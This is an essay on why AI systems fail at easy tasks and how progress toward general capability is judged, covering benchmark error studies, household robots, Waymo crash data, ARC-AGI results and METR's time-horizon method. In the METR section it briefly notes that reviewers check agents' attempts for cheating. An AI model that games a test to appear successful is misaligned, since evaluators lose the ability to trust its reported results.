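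Mitchell blames the way language models learn. She cites a 2022 essay in which the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence. Today's leading models also learn from images and from practice with rewards, so they are not quite the systems LeCun and Browning described.

In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "these models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people" (*We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*). In his example, a user asks a model to fix a bug, and the model apologises and introduces a second one. When the user points that out, it apologises again and brings back the first.

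Sutskever also compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. A second student practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career, and Sutskever thought models were like the first student, only more so. When asked what the second student has, he could only say that they have "it". He had opinions about the missing principle but said he couldn't discuss them freely.

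One reply is that people's abilities are uneven too, and results from the Google benchmark support this. When asked about an event that never happened, three of four people named a real treaty. Three of four also left out or added a letter when listing the capital letters in a sentence. People found logical deduction questions the hardest, while models almost always got them right.

This is a fair reply to anyone who treats unevenness as proof that a machine isn't intelligent, but it matters less to someone deciding whether to rely on one. People have long known each other's weaknesses and arranged work around them, which is why shops have tills and pilots have checklists. Users of AI have had only a few years to learn its weaknesses, and the systems change every few months.

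Another reply is that the failures shrink with each generation. On a single try, the older GPT-5.6 Sol got 87% of the Google questions right and GPT-6.2 Astra got 98%, about a sixth as many errors. Consistent success rose from 54% to 92%. Anthropic's Claude Fable went from 50% to 74% between versions 5.1 and 5.2. Some of the gain over older models may come from how the team chose the questions, since it picked ones that models of that period got wrong. However, GPT-5.6 Sol was not among the models used to choose them.

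The easy tasks that models fail also change over time. Kelly and colleagues recommend replacing the questions regularly, because people will come to regard harder and harder tasks as basic. That is sensible, but it makes progress difficult to judge. Models look as if they have nearly solved the problem when tested on a fixed list of old failures, and as if they haven't improved when tested on newly collected ones. To find out how common such failures are, researchers would need a random sample of the easy things people actually ask for.

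### What causes the failures?

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting (23%). More than half of the counting errors were near misses. Models repeatedly had trouble with partly hidden or overlapping objects, such as keys bunched on a ring. These figures are approximate because Claude Fable 5.2, one of the models tested, classified the errors. A second model assigned the same cause in 84% of cases.

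The way models take in images is an obvious possible cause. Typically, a program cuts the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, which the network processes along with the words. If the numbers don't preserve where one key ends and the next begins, the model can't recover that boundary by reasoning for longer.

The effect of extra reasoning fits this explanation. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its consistent success on maths and symbol manipulation fell from 98% to 55%, but on images it fell only from 70% to 67%. Writing out steps evidently helps a model carry out a procedure but does little to help when the model has misread the picture.

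But the same result would appear if the numbers contained the detail and the network failed to use it, and Kelly and colleagues did not test which happens. One could test this by giving a model the same scene as a picture and as a written description. Either way, the weakness can be reduced. Consistent success on images rose from 74% to 90% between versions 6 and 6.2 of OpenAI's Astra. Version 6.2's lowest score is 89%, on reasoning and language, though that category has only 18 groups.

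Uneven training data better explains some of the errors on text. In 8% of the wrong answers, a model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, missing the detail that the question had changed. GPT-4's trouble with sums in base 9 was similar. The training text may contain the usual version of a riddle thousands of times but never the altered one, so the model gives the usual answer by default.

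Evidence from general knowledge is more mixed. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) tested 30 models on a French quiz. The easiest topics included Microsoft, Alan Turing and cities of the world, while the hardest included French cheeses and the French comedian Jean-Marie Bigard. The web probably has more text about Microsoft than about Bigard, but the tennis player John McEnroe was also among the hardest topics, and plenty has been written about him. Unless the McEnroe questions were more obscure, the amount of data can't fully explain why some topics were harder.

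Sutskever suggested that the exercises companies choose for reinforcement learning could be another source of unevenness. In the first stage of training nobody has to choose the material, because the model reads everything available, but in the later stage people have to decide what it should practise. Sutskever suspected that they take inspiration, without quite meaning to, from the benchmarks on which they want the next model to do well. If the resulting skills don't spread far beyond the exercises, the model will do very well on tests but disappoint in use. Outsiders would find this explanation hard to check, since companies don't publish their exercises.

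A third explanation is that models hardly learn while people are using them. Once training ends, the weights normally stay fixed. A model can use anything in the current conversation, and some products save notes for later, but a correction from one user doesn't make the model better at the task for the next user. By contrast, a new employee who miscounts the stock on Monday will probably do better on Tuesday. Researchers call this ability to keep learning from experience "continual learning".

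Sutskever thinks continual learning is central. Humans start with some basic skills and learn the rest as they go, but in his view the term AGI has misled people into imagining a finished mind that can already do every job. He expects a very capable future system to resemble a "superintelligent 15-year-old" that knows little but can go out and learn to be a programmer or a doctor.

This is an argument, not an experimental result, and it doesn't explain the errors on the Google benchmark very well. The people who took that test saw each question once, without correction, and mostly answered correctly. A lack of continual learning better explains why a known error can last for months, until the company releases a new model.

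Models may also be bad at detecting their own mistakes. Mitchell lists this among their main weaknesses and gives the example of a model that writes equally confident summaries of real books and books that don't exist. A system that could detect when it was likely to be wrong could check its work or ask for help, and its failures would then matter much less.

In the Google tests, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the cases where they failed, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. Kelly and colleagues didn't count how often the models expressed doubt when they were right, so the differences may reflect a general habit of hedging more than an ability to recognize likely errors. In 42 of 132 errors on simple text procedures, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote down a different final answer. Small models made nearly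 all of the 132 errors.

People seem to have a running sense of how well they are doing. Sutskever compared it to a value function in reinforcement learning, which estimates how well a task is going before the final result is known. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. Teenagers learning to drive notice immediately how badly they are driving, and he thought about ten hours of practice was enough for them. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, a model gets no feedback until it has finished. Sutskever expected value functions to make training faster, but he said anything they achieve is possible without them, only more slowly.

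The perception problem has the most direct evidence of the four explanations, and it covers most of the errors that Kelly and colleagues collected. The others are plausible, but researchers have mostly argued for them from examples. Poor generalisation may underlie several of them, but for now the term mostly describes the problem without explaining it.

### Household robots

A home robot has to see correctly and then act on what it sees. NEO, made by the Norwegian-American company 1X, is one of the first humanoid robots for the home. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month, and was due to reach American homes at the end of 2026, according to Mielnik's *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (2026). At first it would not work fully on its own, and human operators would steer it, which raises questions about privacy. By October NEO was on sale, but an operator in a virtual-reality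 headset controlled it, according to the Russian magazine Компьютерра (*Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом*, 2026).

The robot's body does not seem to be the main obstacle. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, describes hands with artificial tendons, a sense of touch and control over grip strength, but judges that NEO still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores. If a human operator can do a chore through the robot's cameras and hands, the hardware is good enough for that chore and only the control is missing.

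How much NEO can do alone is hard to judge because household robots seem to have no public record of successes and failures like the crash statistics for cars. But even a robot that did 20 small jobs a day and got 97% of them right would make about four mistakes a week. Users may overlook a chatbot's mistake in counting the mugs in a picture, but they would return a robot that dropped four mugs a week.

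Scarce data is a large part of the difficulty. Language models learned from an enormous amount of text that people had already written for other reasons. No comparable record exists of the movements needed to load a dishwasher, and video shows what hands do but not how hard they press. Remote operation can supply training data by pairing what the robot's cameras record with the commands a skilled person gives. A company's operators can therefore do the housework and produce training examples at the same time.

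Robots can also be trained in simulation. Sutskever said that a huge amount of simulated training can make robots dexterous, but that teaching a real robot to pick up a new skill as quickly as a person does "seems very out of reach". He allowed that evolution may have given people a head start in moving and seeing, much as Moravec argued. But he didn't think evolution could explain why people also learn mathematics and programming so efficiently, because those are too recent. That suggested to him that people have a better way of learning. If so, more demonstrations will help robots with the chores shown, but each new kitchen may bring problems that the demonstrations didn't cover.

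### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are much further along, and the evidence about them is far better. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, carries paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. Its service reached 14 US cities in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In California alone, it completed about 1.5 million driverless rides that month, about 51,000 a day, according to state data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

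On its safety page, Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers on similar streets. The figures cover 271 million driverless miles up to June 2026:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Any airbag deployed | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo chose the methods and has an interest in the result, so an outside check is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, went through the crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and decided which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts Waymo's rate of such crashes 68% below that of human drivers, over about 50 million miles. The rate was 76% lower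 in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the data covered few miles. The study itself, *Rise of the machines*, also found that the driverless cars were unlikely to have been the striking vehicle or the main cause.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out two limits of the study. Waymo's cars stayed off freeways, where human drivers have 22% of their police-reported crashes. The cars also often drive empty, so fewer people are on board to get hurt. This matters for the injury figures because Hubbard found that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. But empty seats don't protect people on the street, and Waymo reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists. The exact percentages are debatable, but only a very large bias could erase the difference.

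Ng was right that machines could learn to judge whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian, but running a taxi service takes much more than that. In 2007 six driverless cars finished a 60-mile course of mock city streets in a contest held by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In 2009 Google started the project that became Waymo. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, 13 years after that demonstration, and didn't reach Los Angeles until 2023.

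Rare events explain much of the delay. By Waymo's figures, an average human driver on these streets has a serious crash about once every 4.8 million miles. In February 2023 Waymo (2023) described its first million driverless miles, which included two collisions of the kind that people report to the police. Average human drivers would have an 81% chance (e^−0.21) of covering that distance without a serious crash, so the absence of one would have proved very little. Even with no serious crashes, it takes about 14 million miles to be 95% confident that a car's rate is below the human one. If a company changes its software substantially in the meantime, it can't simply count the old miles as evidence for the new version.

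Rare situations also make training difficult. A self-driving car may drive for years before it encounters a mattress sliding across the road, and it has to respond sensibly the first time. People can usually manage because they know what mattresses are and how objects move at speed. People also learn to drive with very little practice, though Sutskever noted that they start with excellent vision. He thought that at five he could already recognise cars well enough for driving. Engineers had to find other ways to prepare a car for situations it might encounter only once.

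How good a system must be before anyone can use it also depends on how much harm an error could do. A chatbot that is right 97% of the time is useful, but nobody would ride in a driverless taxi with the same error rate. The public may demand more of machines than of people. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of state road-safety officials, said in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that for years people had expected driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. There is some reason for this double standard, because a fault in shared software can affect thousands of cars rather than just one driver's.

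Waymo's cars can drive without human supervision only under certain conditions, which makes them Level 4 on the industry's scale of automation. A Level 5 car could drive itself wherever and whenever a person can, and IIHS notes that no such car exists.

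## Does success on a narrow task show progress towards general capability?

Driverless cars took 13 years to get from a successful demonstration to a public service, even though everyone knew what a working service would look like. Nobody has as clear an idea of what general intelligence would look like, so it is much harder to tell whether an early success is a step towards it.

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on machine translation, thought AI researchers regularly made the mistake of assuming that once a computer had done something for the first time, only technical work remained. He called this the "fallacy of the successful first step". In a 1966 talk he said that going from nothing to a poor performance is a much smaller step than going from a poor performance to a good one.

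Daniel Bobrow's 1964 program STUDENT solved algebra problems written in English by cutting sentences at words such as "times" and "equals" and turning the pieces into equations. Because it always treated "times" as multiplication, it read "the number of times I went to the movies" as "the number of" multiplied by "I went to the movies". Bobrow called the program "a first step toward natural language communication with computers". Computers did later come to handle ordinary English, but the method they use has almost nothing in common with STUDENT's.

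The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus went further than Bar-Hillel, who thought researchers underestimated how far they still had to go. Dreyfus doubted that their approach would lead to intelligence at all. Mitchell quotes his 2012 description of the first-step fallacy, in which researchers believe they are "inching along a continuum" towards AI and count even trivial improvements as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a moon landing, when climbing could bring it slightly closer to the moon but never get it there.

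Mitchell's 2021 list of four fallacies about AI begins with the same idea, the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. In *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021) report a more cautious objection from a workshop that year. A chess computer's intelligence may differ significantly from the kind people use in everyday life, in which case advances in one may not apply to the other.

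Early success doesn't guarantee later success, and whether it is evidence at all depends on the case. A result supports a claim only if the result is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. If a program would have won at chess whether or not its method led towards general intelligence, we learn very little about general intelligence from its victory.

### Papert's reply

In the 1960s, Hubert Dreyfus divided intelligent activity into four types and claimed that digital computers could handle only two of them. According to him, they could handle checkers but not chess or everyday language. Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked on AI at MIT, replied in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) that Dreyfus had assumed this division without demonstrating it.

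Dreyfus's main evidence was that AI had stagnated after its early successes. Papert objected that Dreyfus never said how he measured progress, and that most of the programs he discussed were among the first of their kind. Dreyfus also asked simply whether computers could play chess. Papert thought the sensible question was how well a computer of a given size could play, since a failure on a small 1950s machine didn't show what a machine with a million times the capacity could do.

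While one of Dreyfus's papers was in press, Papert also arranged for him to play against Richard Greenblatt's chess program at MIT. Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess, and the program beat him.

Dreyfus's pessimism did have a real obstacle behind it, though, as some of Papert's own arithmetic shows. If a player always has five possible moves, looking four moves ahead means considering 5⁴ = 625 sequences, but looking 20 moves ahead means considering 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion. A program that tries everything can therefore do well on a small problem and be useless on a larger one. In a 1973 report for the British government, the mathematician James Lighthill blamed many of AI's failures on this "combinatorial explosion". He was fairly positive about specialised programs but thought a general-purpose one was "as remote as ever".

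A letter in The New York Review of Books pointed out that better rules of thumb might soon let programs ignore most of the sequences, which would weaken Lighthill's argument. This happened in chess but not for the general-purpose programs of the time, and funding for them collapsed.

Papert didn't think a program that did one thing well was intelligent. He expected that even a mildly intelligent robot would need much more knowledge than one programmer could put into a computer of the day. But he thought critics were judging the research by the wrong standard. The Wright brothers' first powered flight lasted only 12 seconds, but it mattered because a pilot could control the aircraft. This example is a good reply to anyone who dismisses an early result because it is small. It helps less in deciding which early results matter, because we know in hindsight that the Wrights' design led to further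 progress and many others did not. Papert showed that Dreyfus had not proved there was a gap between narrow success and general intelligence, but he had no proof that a continuous path connected them either.

### Deep Blue, Watson and AlphaGo

Three famous victories over human champions let us test the fallacy with hindsight. For each, it helps to separate what the finished system could do on other tasks from what other researchers could do with its methods.

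IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Mitchell notes that some people greeted the win as the first step of an AI revolution. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second on chips designed for chess, and scored them with a formula that chess experts had helped to tune. It could not play checkers. Chess programs still use its style of search, but little of it carried over to language models. By the test above, the victory was poor evidence of progress towards general intelligence, because a fast enough search was going to win at chess anyway.

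IBM described its next champion, Watson, as "a first step into cognitive systems". In 2011 Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* by collecting possible answers from stored documents and scoring them with more than 100 separate programs. IBM then tried to sell Watson for use in medicine. MD Anderson, a cancer centre in Texas, spent about $62 million on a Watson project and shelved it before the system was used on patients. Modern language models also often look up documents before they answer, but a single network now performs most of the tasks that IBM's engineers divided among Watson's parts.

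DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, could only play Go, but DeepMind later adapted its method to other tasks. AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest moves, another to estimate who was winning, and a search to combine the two. In 2017, AlphaZero used a simpler version of this method to learn chess, the Japanese game shogi and Go, each from scratch and without human games to copy. In 2024, DeepMind adapted the method to formal proofs, and the resulting program, AlphaProof, contributed to the silver-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

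AlphaGo's method transferred to other tasks even though its skill did not, but only part of that method reached today's reasoning models. Like AlphaGo, these models learn by trial and reward. DeepSeek also tried AlphaGo's kind of search while developing its reasoning model, but reported that the search did not work well. One difficulty is that there are far more ways to continue a piece of text than a game of Go.

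A program that excels at a narrow task may still fail at parts of it. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program based on AlphaGo's methods. He surrounded stones in an unusual way that most good human players would have recognized as dangerous. Another program had found this tactic by searching for KataGo's weaknesses.

Observers at the time could have partly judged how widely each of the three systems' methods would apply by how much of it was specific to its task. Engineers built Deep Blue around knowledge of chess. AlphaGo contained much less knowledge of Go, and AlphaZero needed little more than the rules. A method with little built-in knowledge of its task is more likely to work on other tasks, though it won't necessarily work on all of them.

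### Misleading names

The words people use to describe what a system does can make these judgements harder. An IBM executive said that Watson could "read all of the health-care texts in the world in seconds". A doctor who had read all those texts would know a great deal of medicine, so the word "read" suggested an ability that nobody had shown Watson to have.

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned that researchers could mislead people, most of all themselves, by giving parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL". He called these names wishful mnemonics. A researcher who names a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he should be trying to prove. McDermott advised calling it something like "G0034" and then seeing whether the researcher could convince anyone that G0034 carried out some part of understanding. He thought the General Problem Solver, an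 early program by Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw, would have caused less needless excitement if it had been called the "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

Mitchell extended the warning to benchmarks. Researchers had named language tests after the skills they hoped to measure, such as "reading comprehension" and "general language understanding". Programs outscored people on these tests, but the tests covered only limited versions of those skills, the people were mostly low-paid online workers, and the programs sometimes used shortcuts in the data. Journalists still reported that computers were getting better than humans at reading.

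McDermott's advice is useful because researchers who follow it have to say which results would justify the more impressive name. A program with a dull name like G0034 might still really understand something, so renaming doesn't settle the question.

### One system, many tasks

Mitchell's examples of supposed first steps also included GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, which someone had called a "step toward general intelligence". This example looks different now because GPT-3, though trained only to predict text, could translate a sentence, answer a trivia question or add two small numbers if a user gave it a few examples. It did all of these tasks with the same weights, whereas Deep Blue could only play chess.

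Later developments also count in GPT-3's favour. Today's reasoning models use the same basic kind of network and the same first stage of training as GPT-3, with more computation, more data and additional training with rewards. If the systems that now prove theorems are closer to general capability, then GPT-3 was a step towards it, and anyone who said so in 2020 was right, though they may have been guessing.

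Still, a model's training data can prepare it well for a task that nobody designed it to do. GPT-3's training text, for example, contained translations, quizzes and sums. A system trained on most of the public internet can look general because the internet covers so many tasks. A weaker form of Dreyfus's objection therefore still applies. Such a system might keep gaining skills as long as people supply examples, without ever getting better at dealing with something new.

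### Skill and the ability to acquire it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can give a system that skill by programming in the solution or training it on unlimited examples. He instead defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

Leaving out the weights and averages, his measure for a single task has this shape:

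efficiency = difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

"Difficulty of generalising" means how far the test goes beyond what the system has already seen. Prior knowledge is what the system has before it starts the task, whether from a programmer or from evolution. Experience is what it then learns from. If two programs both win 90% of their matches at a new game, one after 100 practice matches and the other after 10 million, they have the same skill, but the first is far more intelligent by this measure. A program would get almost no credit if its author had written the winning strategy into it.

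Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because Chollet defined them by the length of the shortest computer program that solves a problem, and no general procedure can find that length. He therefore designed a test that keeps the denominator roughly constant by using puzzles that require only very basic knowledge and giving only a few examples of each.

Not everyone defines intelligence as efficiency. At the 2021 workshop, the philosopher Daniel Dennett came close to Chollet's view when he described intelligence as the capacity to "know what to do when you don't know what to do". David Krakauer, who heads the Santa Fe Institute, was more willing to call a system intelligent for competence in a narrow domain. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Joseph Chen (2026) compared six definitions, including learning efficiency, and preferred one based on predicting the future and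 benefiting from the predictions. Deep Blue can count as somewhat intelligent under Krakauer's definition but not under Chollet's, even when the people applying them agree on everything it did.

### Three versions of ARC-AGI

Chollet's test is now called ARC-AGI. Each puzzle in the first version shows a few pairs of coloured grids, linked by a hidden rule that turns the left grid into the right one. The rule might be to fill in every closed shape, or to continue a line until it hits a wall. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as the idea of an object, small numbers and simple geometry, so a system can't solve many of them just by having read a great deal.

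GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles. In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored about 88%, at an estimated $4,500 a puzzle. In February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 96% at about $7 a puzzle. The same model scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set from March 2025, at about $14 a puzzle. By the spring of 2026 The Decoder described both versions as effectively saturated, largely because of extra software that developers had built around the models.

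The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests, also holds a contest in which programs must run offline with limited computing power. The 2025 winner scored 24.03% on ARC-AGI-2 at about 20 cents a puzzle. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in the 2026 contest and that Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms that the score came from the hidden part of the test.

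ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small video games. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the player gets no instructions and has to explore, work out the goal, learn how the game behaves and plan. People can solve all the games. To score a completed level, the benchmark divides a person's number of actions by the agent's and squares the result, so an agent that takes ten times as many actions as a person gets only 1%.

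At first, every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. ARC Prize reviewed 160 recordings of the two models' play. In one common failure, a model correctly identified what a single action did but misinterpreted the game as a whole.

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also did badly, which puzzled its developers. Sol had solved open problems in mathematics and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed, so they expected it to manage simple puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the trouble to the test's official software set-up, which did not preserve the model's reasoning from one move to the next. When OpenAI kept that reasoning and let the model condense long histories, the score tripled.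 Sol then solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official set-up.

The foundation has since reported results for both arrangements. In its standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to write. The alternative, which it calls a provider adapter, keeps the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September, gives these scores and total costs:

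| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| Very high | 59.3% for $37,317 | 98.4% for $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |

The test cost less to run when Astra reasoned more, because it needed fewer actions. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It also wrote down each game's rules in its own compact shorthand, which is much closer to what the designers wanted to see than GPT-5.5's failures were. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, became the first model to score 100%, again with the provider adapter.

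### What the ARC-AGI scores show

The table is a reason to be cautious about treating a score as a property of a model. At maximum effort, the same model scored 36 percentage points higher when the software handled its memory differently. OpenAI's complaint about the standard set-up seems fair to me for comparisons with people, since the human players kept their memories between moves. But the standard set-up treats all models alike, and deciding what to write down is itself a useful skill.

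The models may have practised on similar games before the test. The foundation keeps the test games hidden, but it has published 25 similar ones, and a company could create thousands more to train on. Chollet's formula would count that practice as experience and lower the result, but the test's scoring counts only the actions taken during the test. GPT-6 Astra came out within months of models that scored below 1%, and outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from better general learning and how much from practice on such games.

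The contest also shows that a high score can come from a narrow system, even when the test's designer worked hard to prevent it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the contest entries as methods built specifically for the ARC Prize. Yi-Chia Chen did what the contest asked, but a program that scores 91.25% on a test of general learning and can't do anything else is more like Deep Blue than like a person who is good at puzzles.

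The ARC Prize Foundation doesn't treat a perfect score on its ARC-AGI tests as AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It uses the tests to find the "residual gap" between current systems and that standard, and it makes a new version when the old one stops revealing a gap. On this reading, a low score is more informative than a high one, which mostly means that the gap is in something the test doesn't measure. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that users were still finding faults in the model after it scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3.

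This is reasonable, but any test rebuilt around what current models get wrong can make progress look smaller than it is. The speed at which models improve is more informative than their starting score. Models took about five years to reach 88% on the first version, but less than six months to reach 99.9% on the third. McDermott's criticism of naming programs after the abilities researchers hope they have might also apply to putting "AGI" in the name of a set of puzzles.

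### Do scores rise together because of a shared ability?

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, as we would expect if the tests draw on a common ability. Researchers study this pattern with factor analysis and similar methods, which look for a few hidden quantities that would account for many correlated scores. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) found a strong general factor in the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that a single quantity accounted for about 80% of the variation between models on standard benchmarks.

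Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI used this regularity to put models and benchmarks on one scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). They gave each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and chose the numbers that best fit the known results with the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 1, a model two points above the difficulty should score 88%, and one a point below should score 27%. The scale can compare an old model with a new one even if they have no benchmark in common, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks.

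A single number per model, C, works well as a summary, but the method assumes from the start that one number is enough. Two models with the same C may have quite different strengths, which show up only as errors in the fit. Even a very good fit wouldn't explain why the scores are correlated.

A made-up example shows the trap. Five successive models take two tests:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
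|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on test A | 20 | 40 | 50 | 70 | 80 |
| Score on test B | 10 | 20 | 50 | 60 | 90 |
| Gain on test A | | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Gain on test B | | 10 | 30 | 10 | 30 |

The average scores are 52 and 46. Multiplying each model's distances from the two averages and adding the products gives 2,940. The squared distances add up to 2,280 for test A and 4,120 for test B, so the correlation is 2,940 / √(2,280 × 4,120), or 0.96.

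A correlation between scores on two tests is weaker evidence of a shared ability than it looks, because any two things that rise steadily will correlate. If one team worked on coding for test A and another worked on images for test B, both scores could rise even if neither team's work helped the other. Among children, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age.

The correlation between the gains, however, is exactly −1. Whenever the models improved most on test A, they improved least on test B. Perhaps the company had limited computing power and the two teams took turns using it. Four gains are far too few to prove anything, but they show that a correlation of 0.96 between scores is compatible with two skills that compete for resources.

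At least three factors could raise real models' scores on many tests together. Newer models have usually been trained with more computation and more data, and developers pay attention to the same well-known benchmarks. The public collections that researchers analyse also contain many slightly altered copies of a few original models, so a sample of 591 models contains far fewer independent cases.

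Some controls would help to separate these explanations:

- Compare gains between versions as well as total scores, which removes much of the effect of a general upward trend.
- Compare models of the same age that had similar amounts of computation and data. If those that are better at one test are still better at the other, growth in resources can't be the reason.
- Include tests that developers did not know about, or had no reason to care about, when they trained the models.
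- Train two copies of the same model, give only one of them extra practice on one skill, and test both on something unrelated.

The last of these is the most convincing because it is an experiment. Experiments of this kind have given mixed results on whether practice at mathematics and code helps with other subjects, which suggests that only part of the benefit carries over.

One objection to controlling for computation is that a model that gets better at everything with more computation is becoming more general. The objection is fair for forecasting, because even if extra computation improves coding and image recognition separately, progress at coding still predicts progress at image recognition for as long as companies keep adding computation to both. Whether the gains come from a shared ability matters more for tasks that nobody has trained for, because a shared ability should help with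 those too, whereas separate efforts on coding and image recognition would not.

### When narrow success is informative

An impressive result is better evidence of general progress if the same system also does other things. Deep Blue could only play chess, and AlphaGo, as a finished program, could only play Go. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations is much stronger evidence by this standard, because the agents ran on a general-purpose model that its developers could also use on other problems.

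The tasks must also be new to the system. This is easy to establish for a theorem that nobody had proved, but hard for an exam whose questions resemble thousands on the web. Keeping test items hidden helps, but a system may still have trained on many similar ones.

Success on a narrow task is stronger evidence of general capability when developers didn't train the model for that task. If a company spends months preparing a model for one kind of puzzle, the score shows how well the preparation worked. An equally good score on a kind of puzzle the developers never considered suggests that the model could do well on other tasks they didn't anticipate. Companies train their models heavily on mathematics, so by this standard the recent proofs are weaker evidence of ability in other subjects.

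Finally, the gain has to persist when someone changes the test questions, as Apple's researchers did with school word problems. Researchers can check this without the developer's help by writing new questions after the company finishes training the model.

Outsiders can usually find out whether a system can do other tasks and whether its gains hold when the test items change, but they have much more trouble finding out what it was trained on. A company that wanted its ARC-AGI-3 score to count as evidence of general progress could publish a list of the games its model was trained on, or state that there were none.

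## How do researchers measure what AI systems can and cannot yet deliver?

An employer cannot tell from a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 whether a model could do the company's accounts. Researchers who want to know how much of people's work AI can do have tried three other approaches. They rate tasks by how long people take to do them, score models on a list of human abilities, or give models real jobs and ask someone in the trade whether the result is good enough. The results differ widely, partly because each approach uses different tasks and judges.

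### Rating tasks by human time

In March 2025 the evaluation group METR proposed measuring models by their time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. "Length" here means how long a skilled person needs. It doesn't mean how long the model runs, since agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

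1. METR pays specialists to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. They have about five years of experience on average. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours.
2. An agent attempts each task six times. Software scores the attempts, and reviewers check suspicious ones for cheating.
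3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the length of the task.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve has this form:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

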